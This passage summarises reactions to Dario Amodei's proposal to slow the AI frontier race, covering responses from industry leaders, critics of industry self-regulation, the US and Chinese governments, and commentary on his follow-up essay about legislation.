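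Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would do little about a self-improvement loop that runs inside the companies. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

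*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, and a common speed limit would tend to preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when the limit took effect. This is a good reason for governments or independent bodies to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary.

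The governments that would have to agree to a slowdown were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation and voluntary steps Anthropic was taking. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei proposed five elements as a minimum for any law and opposed a broad federal override of state rules. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. thezvi accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without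 argument that such work will be enough for superintelligence.
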